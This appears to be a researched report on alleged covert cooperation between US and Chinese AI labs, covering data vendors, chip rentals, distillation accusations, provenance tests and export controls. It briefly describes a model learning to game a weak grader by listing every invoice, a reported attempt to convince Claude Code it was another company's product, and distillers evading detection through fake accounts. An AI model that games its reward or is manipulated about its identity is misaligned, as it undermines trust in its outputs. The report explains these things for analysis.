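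| 1 in 1,000 hides a tie; 1% flagged | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 hides a tie; 1% flagged | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 hides a tie; 0.1% flagged | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 hides a tie; two independent checks, each flagging 1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The government could fairly answer that it does not charge everyone it flags. Investigators interview people and obtain bank records and emails, so the share of innocent people among defendants should be far lower than 99%. In the last row, a second independent check removes nearly all the false alarms, which supports this answer.

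The second check helps only if it uses different evidence from the first. Another list of people with Chinese co-authors would flag many of the same innocent researchers. In Chen's case, a useful second check would have been to ask the Energy Department, before arresting him, what its form required.

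## Have American companies helped Chinese labs build their models?

American companies have sold Chinese labs technical support, training data and time on advanced chips, and American investors have bought stakes in Chinese AI companies. The American companies chose to deal with Chinese customers, unlike an employer whose researcher changes jobs and takes knowledge along without its consent. They therefore pass the first test of covert cooperation, but the public evidence does not show that any of them passes the other two.

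| Dealing | Do both sides agree? | Is it joint frontier research? | Do they conceal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia engineers help DeepSeek train more efficiently | Yes | Possibly, but more likely customer support | Not announced; no sign of steps to hide it |
| American vendors sell training data to Chinese labs | Yes | No, unless the vendor helps design the training | Rarely announced; no sign of steps to hide it |
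| Chinese companies rent chips in American data centers | Yes | No | Rarely announced; no sign of steps to hide it |
| American investors buy stakes in Chinese AI companies | Yes | No | Often public |

### Nvidia's work with DeepSeek

On January 28, 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about records that Nvidia had given the committee. In the letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026), he argued that Nvidia's help enabled DeepSeek to reach the frontier. He wanted strict enforcement of a new rule on Nvidia's H200 chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had issued the rule two weeks earlier. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling such chips to China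 with case-by-case review.

The letter combines short quotations from Nvidia with Moolenaar's own interpretation.

| Subject | Nvidia's words, as quoted | Moolenaar's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products" | Nvidia gave "extensive technical support" |
| Method | "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" | Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek make major efficiency gains |
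| Result | "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" | The help undermined export controls |
| Distribution | "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM" | Nvidia set out to spread DeepSeek's models |

The quotations about co-design and chip hours are weaker evidence than they look. DeepSeek used the same words to describe its own work in the technical paper it published with its V3 model in December 2024. An Nvidia employee may have copied them into an internal report about an important customer. Moolenaar did not attach the records to the letter, so a reader cannot tell whether the surrounding text credits Nvidia's engineers.

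The quotation about distribution refers to Nvidia's NIM for DeepSeek's R1 model, which Nvidia announced publicly in January 2025. A NIM is a packaged model that customers can run on Nvidia chips.

The letter gives no date for the technical help, but Reuters reported that it took place in 2024. Moolenaar acknowledges that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist then, and he does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the first American limits on sales to China. It could sell the chip there without a license until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally before then.

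Nvidia replied to the letter that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that the military would have no reason to depend on American technology. This addressed Moolenaar's warning that the Chinese military was adopting DeepSeek's models, but it did not explain what Nvidia's engineers had done for DeepSeek.

### Customer support or joint research?

Help from a chip maker can be very valuable. The thousands of chips training a model must keep exchanging results. The H800 could calculate about as fast as Nvidia's best chip of the time, but its links to other chips were much slower. A developer can get around this by designing the model so that chips exchange less data, and by writing software that keeps them calculating while data is in transit. "Co-design" means designing the model, software and hardware together.

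Suppose that chips spend 40% of a training run waiting, and that engineers reduce this to 20%. The share of time spent on useful work rises from 60% to 80%, so the run takes 25% less time. Without the engineers, the lab would have needed a third more chips to reach the same speed.

Such help has a good commercial explanation. Chip makers often send engineers to important customers, because a customer who gets more out of the chips has a reason to buy more. The engineers also learn what to improve in the next chip. Moolenaar himself writes that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a legitimate commercial partner deserving "standard technical support," and this statement carries extra weight because it weakens his case.

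The main reason to suspect that Nvidia did more than support a customer is that, according to the letter, the help came from its technology development staff. They may have worked with DeepSeek's researchers on the design of V3 itself, which would mean they contributed to a frontier model, or they may have just explained how to program the H800, which would be customer support. The history of changes to DeepSeek's training code and notes from the two companies' meetings would help show which they did.

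Joint research also requires both sides to share in the results. Nvidia benefited from DeepSeek's work, and the letter quotes the company on using R1 to write low-level programs for its chips. But DeepSeek had released R1's weights publicly, so Nvidia could use the model without a private arrangement.

Nvidia probably gave DeepSeek ordinary, if unusually skilled, customer support, but confidence in that judgment is low because the public has seen only fragments of the records. The case is still the best-documented example of undisclosed technical help, which is the middle version of the claim.

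### What data vendors sell

Labs need training data as well as the chips Nvidia supplies. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) estimated that the leading AI labs each spent roughly $1 billion a year on data from specialist vendors. Hovde is the policy director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

Much of the money pays for expert labor. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor's experts also include doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, and it pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among Mercor's main customers.

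Besides written examples and grades, vendors sell practice tasks, each with a simulated workplace and an automatic grader. For example, the workplace might be the accounts department of a company that has paid one invoice twice. The model has to find the duplicate payment and draft a refund request, and the grader checks whether the request names the right invoice and amount.

The model tries the task several times, and because its choices are partly random, the attempts differ. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed. The grader gives each success a score of 1 and each failure a score of 0, so the average is 0.25. In a method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, each attempt is then compared with the average. A simplified version is:

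training signal = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Each success gets a signal of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The training software adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The lab repeats this with thousands of tasks.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The lab therefore needs tasks that the model can do only some of the time, and it has to buy harder ones as the model improves. This helps explain why vendors get repeat orders.

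The grader's quality also matters. If it only checks that the right invoice number appears somewhere in the request, the model may learn to list every invoice. A lab is partly paying for the experts' skill in anticipating such shortcuts.

### How much Chinese labs buy

In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got the figure from two data-labeling entrepreneurs, who based it on estimates of the market's size by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The executives should know what their own companies spend, but they would have had to estimate their competitors' spending.

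If the guess is right, the average is about $83 million per Chinese lab, less than a tenth of Hovde's estimate for a leading lab. The $500 million covers other data services as well as practice tasks, and there is no separate estimate for practice environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Four American vendors reportedly sell to Chinese labs: Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. Sales figures are available for two of them. Roko's Basilisk puts AfterQuery's recurring revenue from Chinese customers at $50 million or more, and says Chinese labs provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, so its Chinese sales in the second quarter were at most about $12 million, or less than $50 million a year at that rate.

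AfterQuery's minimum and Mercor's maximum add up to about $100 million. Surge AI, Turing and other vendors would have to account for the remaining $400 million, unless AfterQuery sells far more than its minimum or the total is too high. The evidence that the trade exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

Some of the data Chinese labs want is close to frontier research. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. A vendor that wrote practice tasks in AI research would be helping a Chinese lab automate its own research, although the vendor could still be acting as an ordinary seller.

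### The dispute over Mercor

On August 30 the New York Post reported that none of the four vendors had responded to its questions about their Chinese customers. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, quoted Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, who said companies that want US government contracts should not help a "Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI." The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of such companies in January 2025. McCaul objected to the vendors' choice of customers but did not allege that they were doing joint research.

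In early December the founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticized Mercor for selling to China. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese customers, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account based on Forbes. He said they brought in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

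His admission is good evidence because it was bad for Mercor's reputation. The figure of less than 1% deserves more caution because a low number suits the company. It does not necessarily contradict the earlier 2%, since the two may cover different periods, and the Chinese share could have fallen as the rest of the business grew. Mercor's critics also have a stake, because they compete with it for American customers.

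The most serious version of the accusation is that Mercor sold OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. The American labs would be victims if Mercor resold tasks they had paid to keep exclusive, but hiring new experts to write similar tasks for a Chinese lab would be an ordinary sale. Contracts and copies of the tasks could show which happened, but neither side has published any.

### How one supplier can make two models alike

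A vendor that serves labs in both countries can make their models behave similarly even if it never reuses a task. If the same lawyers write legal exercises for an American lab and a Chinese lab, they will probably reward the same kind of memo, with the same order of arguments and the same cautious phrases. Each model then learns those habits separately.

The models can also share mistakes. If the vendor reuses a grader that ignores a certain error, neither model is penalized for it in training, and both can end up making it. An investigator who found the same odd mistake in both models might conclude that one lab had copied the other or that the two had trained their models together.

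Before treating a similarity between two labs' models as a sign of cooperation, an investigator should check whether the labs bought data from the same vendor. A shared vendor would mainly explain similarities in the kind of work it sold, not nearly identical weights.

### The House report of November 2026

Congress included the data trade in a wider inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, released the results on November 20, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

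One of the report's five findings is that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC [People's Republic of China] models." It also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, though American companies agreed only to the data sales.

The inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner relied on classified briefings, conversations with AI developers and security executives, and company documents. Their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, as recipients of requests for documents and briefings. All three were included as users of AI models, and none is a data vendor. The report is therefore a better source on who uses Chinese models than on who supplies their training data. Its recommendations have a heading on punishing unauthorized copying but none on data sales.

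### Could Washington stop the data sales?

Dagher, who wants the sales banned, argues that officials could stop them under existing law.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of software and technical information as well as physical goods. A simulated workplace is software, and instructions for solving an engineering problem may be technical information. Under the act, the department could require a license for the most valuable of these products, or for sales to particular buyers.

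The US government already restricts exports to companies on its Entity List, including Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. An American vendor generally needs a license to send Zhipu software from the United States, even software it could freely send to other Chinese companies. Adding more labs to the list would therefore restrict some data sales without a new rule on training data.

A general ban would be harder to defend. Export rules define controlled technology in terms of making or using particular items, and a lawyer's comments on a contract may not fit that definition. Published information is also mostly exempt, so a ban might not cover data sets that their owners made public.

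Vendors could also argue that written answers and grades are speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, although it said national security can justify limits. The main American sanctions law also exempts "informational materials."

It would also be odd to require a license for practice tasks when the finished model that learned from them needs none. In November 2026, BIS formally removed a control it had never enforced on exporting the weights of advanced AI models (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

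A ban might also send Chinese labs to vendors elsewhere. According to Palazzolo, the Australian company Appen increasingly serves Chinese model builders. Chinese labs could also hire experts directly, though they would have to find them, check their work and build the graders.

Hovde recommends that BIS first take the milder step of monitoring data vendors' foreign customers and investors. This would help officials learn how large the trade is before deciding whether to restrict it. It would also make an undisclosed sale harder to use as cover for a joint project. Licenses for named buyers and for the most sensitive subjects, such as cybersecurity, are easier to justify legally than a ban on all training data.

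### Rented chips in American data centers

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. A customer rents time on chips in a data center abroad, sends over its data and software, and downloads the results.

A chip's location matters legally because the main license requirement for advanced chips applies to destinations outside the United States, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains. A chip in Virginia has not been exported, even if the person using it is in Beijing. Citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement, The Information reported in an undated article that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, an American company. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other providers.

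The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that data centers in the United States provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that ByteDance accounts for most of this. The center estimates that by the end of 2026 the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips from American providers, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

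Sixty thousand such chips would be enough for a very large training run, but ByteDance may use many of them for other purposes. It still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, which also needs computing power.

Most of the renting takes place in other countries. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of cloud computing (2026). The study suggests that Chinese companies prefer data centers outside the United States because US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the country. For the same reason, an American data center would be a poor place to hide a joint project from the US government.

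A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts the foreign route. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives in the government's unit of chip performance, equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was aimed at data centers in third countries. The rule does not restrict rentals inside the United States.

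Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. The House has passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*.

A cloud provider sells computing time and normally has no part in designing the customer's model, so renting chips doesn't count as joint research. A rental could still hide a joint project if an American lab paid a Chinese partner's cloud bill through another company. Many Chinese companies rent chips for ordinary reasons, so a rental alone is weak evidence of such an arrangement. An unexplained American payer would be much stronger evidence.

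### American money in Chinese AI companies

American investors were once a major source of money for Chinese AI. CSET, the Georgetown research center, found that 167 of them took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money the companies raised. The total includes money from other investors in those deals, so the American contribution was smaller.

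Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have banned some of these investments, including those in companies that develop AI for military use or train models above certain sizes. Investors must report some others. The rules generally exempt publicly traded shares, so an American fund can still buy stock in Alibaba.

Buying a few shares on an exchange gives the investor no role in research. A venture capital firm can have more influence, since it may get a seat on the board and introduce the company to customers and engineers. In 2025 the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, then a Chinese startup. The deal was public, and Benchmark has no AI lab of its own.

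An investment by an American lab would deserve closer attention, because the lab could receive technical information as well as a financial return. The terms would matter most, since a right to see unpublished training results or a promise to lend researchers would be evidence of joint work, while a share of future profits would not.

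## Are similarities between US and Chinese models a sign of cooperation?

Similarities between American and Chinese models are rarely a sign of cooperation. Labs in both countries read the same papers, train on much of the same web text and sometimes buy from the same data vendors. American companies and officials also accuse Chinese labs of training on the outputs of American models without permission. Technical tests can sometimes show that one model descends from another, but they can't show whether the original developer agreed to it.

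### Why two models can be alike

| Explanation | What the models might share | Does the other lab agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Design and training recipe | Yes, by publishing them |
| Chatbot text on the web | Stock phrases, a chatbot's name | Nobody asks it |
| Open weights | Nearly identical numbers in parts of the model | Yes, if the user follows the license |
| The same data vendor | Habits and mistakes in one kind of work | Nobody asks it |
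| Distillation | Skills, style of reasoning, sometimes a name | Usually not |
| A joint project | Any of the above | Yes |

A joint project could produce any of these similarities, but each also has a more ordinary explanation. Alibaba's first Qwen models, for instance, had much the same design as Meta's Llama because Meta had published that design and Alibaba openly adopted it.

Training on web text explains many of the stranger similarities. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online, and developers collect them with the rest of their web data. In December 2023, users found that Google's Gemini sometimes said it was Baidu's chatbot when asked in Chinese who it was. That answer more likely came from Chinese web pages than from a secret deal between Google and Baidu.

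In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign that Moonshot had trained the model on Anthropic's data. That may be true, but the Gemini case shows that the name a model gives itself is weak evidence of how it was trained. Better evidence comes from the American companies' records.

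### How distillation works

A lab that wants to distill another company's model goes through four steps:

1. It gets access to the teacher model, usually through an ordinary paid account.
2. It writes thousands or millions of prompts that call for a particular skill, such as fixing faulty code.
3. It saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
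4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one word at a time. (Models actually work with pieces of words.) The training software measures each error with a formula:

loss = −ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's next word)

If the student assigns a probability of 20% to the teacher's next word, the loss is about 1.6. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. If the probability rises to 80%, the loss falls to about 0.2. After many such adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for new prompts.

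A teacher model can also grade the student model's outputs, which gives the lab a reward for reinforcement learning. Or the teacher can write out its reasoning, which often teaches the student more than the answer alone.

A lab can distill another developer's model without that developer's cooperation, because the lab needs only the answers that any customer receives. It never sees the model's weights, so according to Toner, distillation cannot copy a whole model, though it can let a lab speed up or skip parts of its own training. She told the Senate that public information did not show how much distillation had helped Chinese developers, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason they had kept up.

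### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude, which the company does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, thus accounted for about 1% of the total. That could still matter, since researchers have improved models with as few as 1,000 well-chosen examples. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and in others to grade answers against a set of criteria.

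Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, request metadata and clues about the infrastructure the accounts used. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, industry partners supported the link because they had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic was already observing MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

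Anthropic is probably in a better position than almost anyone else to see who uses Claude, but outsiders cannot check its records. It also competes with the labs it accused, and it used the statement to argue for export controls. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

Anthropic gave larger figures in a September report. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists five of them. They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives the average per day.

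| Lab | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Per day, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Some of this traffic may not have been distillation. Claude is a popular programming tool, and a Chinese engineer who wants to use it at work also has to get around Anthropic's ban. Anthropic replies that distillation looks different because the same prompt arrives tens of thousands of times, with small variations, from hundreds of coordinated accounts. This pattern is a good way to recognize a distillation campaign, but it doesn't show what share of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges belonged to one.

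### The September 2026 advisory

The US government's most detailed accusation is the September 8 advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, in which the agencies named six Chinese companies and wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how they developed AI. The table combines the accounts in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

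| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training data for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | The M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and multi-step tasks in Step 4 |
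| Z.ai | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies described a gray market of resellers, known as "transfer stations," that sell access to American models cheaply and hide who is using them. They also accused MiniMax of trying to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

Parts of the advisory repeat what Anthropic published in February, including MiniMax's 24-hour switch and DeepSeek's prompts about imagined reasoning. On those points the two documents are probably a single source. The advisory's claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok must come from elsewhere, most likely the companies that run those models or US intelligence.

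The account lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among DeepSeek's targets, but these models all came out in 2025, after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them only for later updates. Some of the older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading, saying it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed price of $2 per hour, and DeepSeek states in its paper that it excludes earlier research and experiments. People who took it for the full cost of building the model were therefore wrong whether or not DeepSeek had distilled anything.

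The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a government can know about a company's conduct without having ordered it. The accusation also involves no American partner.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said that only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. The following week, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot on X of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. He wrote that the company ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switched access methods to avoid detection. He published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

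*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to that lack of evidence and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, because a lab can invent a better design and still train its model on answers from another lab's model.

The September advisory repeated the claim about Fable, and on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's accusation adds more than the advisory does, because OpenAI keeps its own records of who uses its models.

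Moonshot very likely trained on the outputs of American models without permission. Confidence in this judgment is moderate, because two companies with separate records made similar accusations but outsiders cannot examine those records. It is unknown how much of K3's ability comes from those outputs.

The alleged methods are evidence against a partnership, because a lab with Anthropic's secret permission would not need thousands of false accounts or a reseller that hides its identity. Anthropic could give the lab access or send it a file of answers.

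### China's denials and counterclaim

China's commerce ministry answered the accusations about K3 on July 27. It said that the American charges had no factual or legal basis, and that "many U.S. AI companies have distilled from China's models" (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, in translation).

The ministry supported its denial by pointing to the very short interval between the release of American frontier models and the Chinese models that followed. A short interval limits how much a lab could have learned from the newest American model, but the lab could have distilled older models for months beforehand, and fine-tuning on a new model's answers can be quick.

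The ministry named no American company in its counterclaim, but Thinking Machines, the American startup led by Mira Murati, is one clear example. It used data from Kimi K2.5 to train its first model, Inkling, released on July 15. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built Inkling from scratch and used output from Kimi and other open models only in the final training phase.

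The counterclaim is therefore true in at least one case, but that case differs from the alleged Chinese campaigns because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use and Thinking Machines was open about what it had done. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Some people might still see a double standard if they think these terms are unfair, given how much of other people's writing the American labs used without asking.

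After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers around the world use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a lawyer might advise even an innocent company to say nothing while sanctions are under discussion.

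### Would secret partners try to stop each other?

American labs have also taken steps to stop the copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information, which Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) calls unusual for such rivals. Anthropic also passes technical details to cloud providers and the authorities. The White House planned to give American labs information about foreign distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

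These efforts are better evidence than a press release because they inconvenience the labs' own customers. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect. Some of its customers had to change their software as a result, and the safeguards could block a small number of harmless requests. The September advisory also recommends that labs secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. A company would be unlikely to do that to a partner whose model it wanted to improve.

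The evidence applies mainly to the labs that have accused each other. Anthropic's reports make a partnership between Anthropic and Moonshot much less likely, but they have almost no bearing on labs that have never been in dispute with each other. The reports also don't rule out help from a single employee, who could send a friend a training method even while the security team was blocking the friend's company. Two partners could also stage a public quarrel as cover, but they would have to give rivals and the FBI real technical data that might expose the partnership.

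### How provenance tests work

A provenance test checks whether one model was derived from another. Researchers can compare the models' weights or answers, or look for distinctive marks.

Comparing weights is the most reliable method. Training starts from random numbers, so the 12th unit in one model's layer should not especially resemble the 12th unit in an unrelated model. If a developer trains a finished model further, its units mostly stay in the same order. The investigator measures how closely units in the same position match across the two models, then shuffles one model's units 999 times, measuring again each time. For unrelated models, the chance that the original order beats every shuffle is 1 in 1,000.

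In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. Someone who had copied a model could hide the copying from the basic test by rearranging the model's units, so the researchers developed a second test that matches units by how they behave. The second test also performed well, but it has no exact guarantee about false alarms.

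Testing Kimi K3 against Claude this way would require the weights of both models. K3's weights are public, but Claude's are secret, so Anthropic could run the test and outsiders could not. The test could not settle the dispute, because a distilled student starts from its own random weights and never contains its teacher's.

A developer can make distillation detectable by watermarking its model's text. It uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, differently for each word, and makes the model slightly favor one half. Another model trained on that text picks up a trace of the preference. Suppose a suspect model writes 10,000 words and 5,200 come from the favored half, when chance would give about 5,000. A model that had not been trained on watermarked text would score that high only about once in 30,000 tries. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom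 Sander and colleagues detected such training with a false-alarm chance below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

A mark can also be accidental, such as an odd mistake or a skill that comes from a private data set. Neither kind of mark shows how the teacher's text reached the student, because the student's developer might have distilled the teacher deliberately, bought the text from a reseller or collected it from a public website.

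An investigator needs only ordinary access to two models to compare their answers. Unrelated models often give the same answer because they learned the same language and facts, so the investigator first measures how often unrelated models agree. Suppose they continue 1,000 test sentences with the same word 400 times, while the two suspect models agree 550 times. Chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 30, so the extra agreement probably has another cause.

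Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena tested this method on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). The test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. The models were far smaller than frontier models, and many of them were derived from others. A larger share of the positive results would be false among randomly chosen pairs of labs, where one lab's model is rarely derived from the other's.

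The comparison models also have to be well chosen, or an investigator could mistake a shared data vendor for descent.

Writing style is a weaker guide to distillation. In 2025 the detection company Copyleaks trained software to recognize text from four families of models. It reported a false-alarm rate of 0.04% on those families, which shows only that the software can tell them apart. The software attributed 74% of the texts it tested from DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI. But it found no match for 99% of the texts from Microsoft's phi-4, which Microsoft had openly trained on data from OpenAI's models, so it is not a reliable way to identify distilled models.

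### The Llama3-V case

In 2024, American students copied a Chinese model. At the end of May, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about images. They said it performed nearly as well as much larger models and cost less than $500 to train.

Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese startup ModelBest and a Tsinghua University lab had released earlier that month. The code and settings were nearly the same, with some names changed.

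The most telling evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips that belong to Tsinghua, and made the same mistakes as the Chinese model. This ability was an accidental mark of the Chinese model, which its team had trained on images of the strips that they had scanned and labeled themselves and had not published. The two Stanford students apologized and withdrew Llama3-V, saying that the third developer had written the code.

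Stanford students built a model that could read the bamboo strips, a skill that depended on unpublished data from Tsinghua. The students had used the Chinese team's work without credit. The team had published its model's weights, which already contained the skill, so nobody at Tsinghua had to share the data. Without knowing this, someone could have mistaken the shared skill for proof of a secret partnership.

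### Cursor and Kimi

A similar discovery involved the coding tool Cursor, whose maker released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning Moonshot. A developer who examined the tool's traffic found an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5." Cursor then confirmed that it had started from the weights of Kimi K2.5 and trained the model further. Fortune (2026) also reports that Cursor used Kimi to build Composer 2.

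A Moonshot employee reportedly found that Composer 2 divided text into the same pieces as Kimi and publicly asked why Cursor was not respecting Kimi's license, which requires large commercial users to display Kimi's name. But the company's official account then congratulated Cursor and said that it had used the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, as part of an authorized commercial partnership. Only this statement, and not the technical evidence, showed that Moonshot had agreed to the use.

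Moonshot had done the pre-training and Cursor much of the later training, which is how two labs might divide a secret joint project. Both companies had agreed to Cursor's use of Kimi, but Cursor did not disclose it at launch. It became public within days, and a Cursor founder said that not mentioning Kimi had been a mistake. There is no public evidence that Moonshot's researchers worked on Composer 2 or received a share in the results, so the public evidence shows only an undisclosed tie.

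A provenance test would have been positive for both Llama3-V and Composer 2, but the students behind Llama3-V had passed off someone else's work as their own, while Cursor had a commercial agreement. To find out whether a lab consented, an investigator needs the license, the contract, the payments or the messages between the two companies.

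## What do export controls forbid, and what has enforcement uncovered?

American export controls mostly restrict advanced chips and sales to particular Chinese organizations. They place far fewer limits on joint research, so an American lab and a Chinese lab could secretly trade many training methods without breaking US law. Enforcement has uncovered smuggling networks and hidden sales by well-known companies, but no jointly trained model.

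### Advanced chips

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, decides which AI chips need a license for China mainly by how fast they are. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

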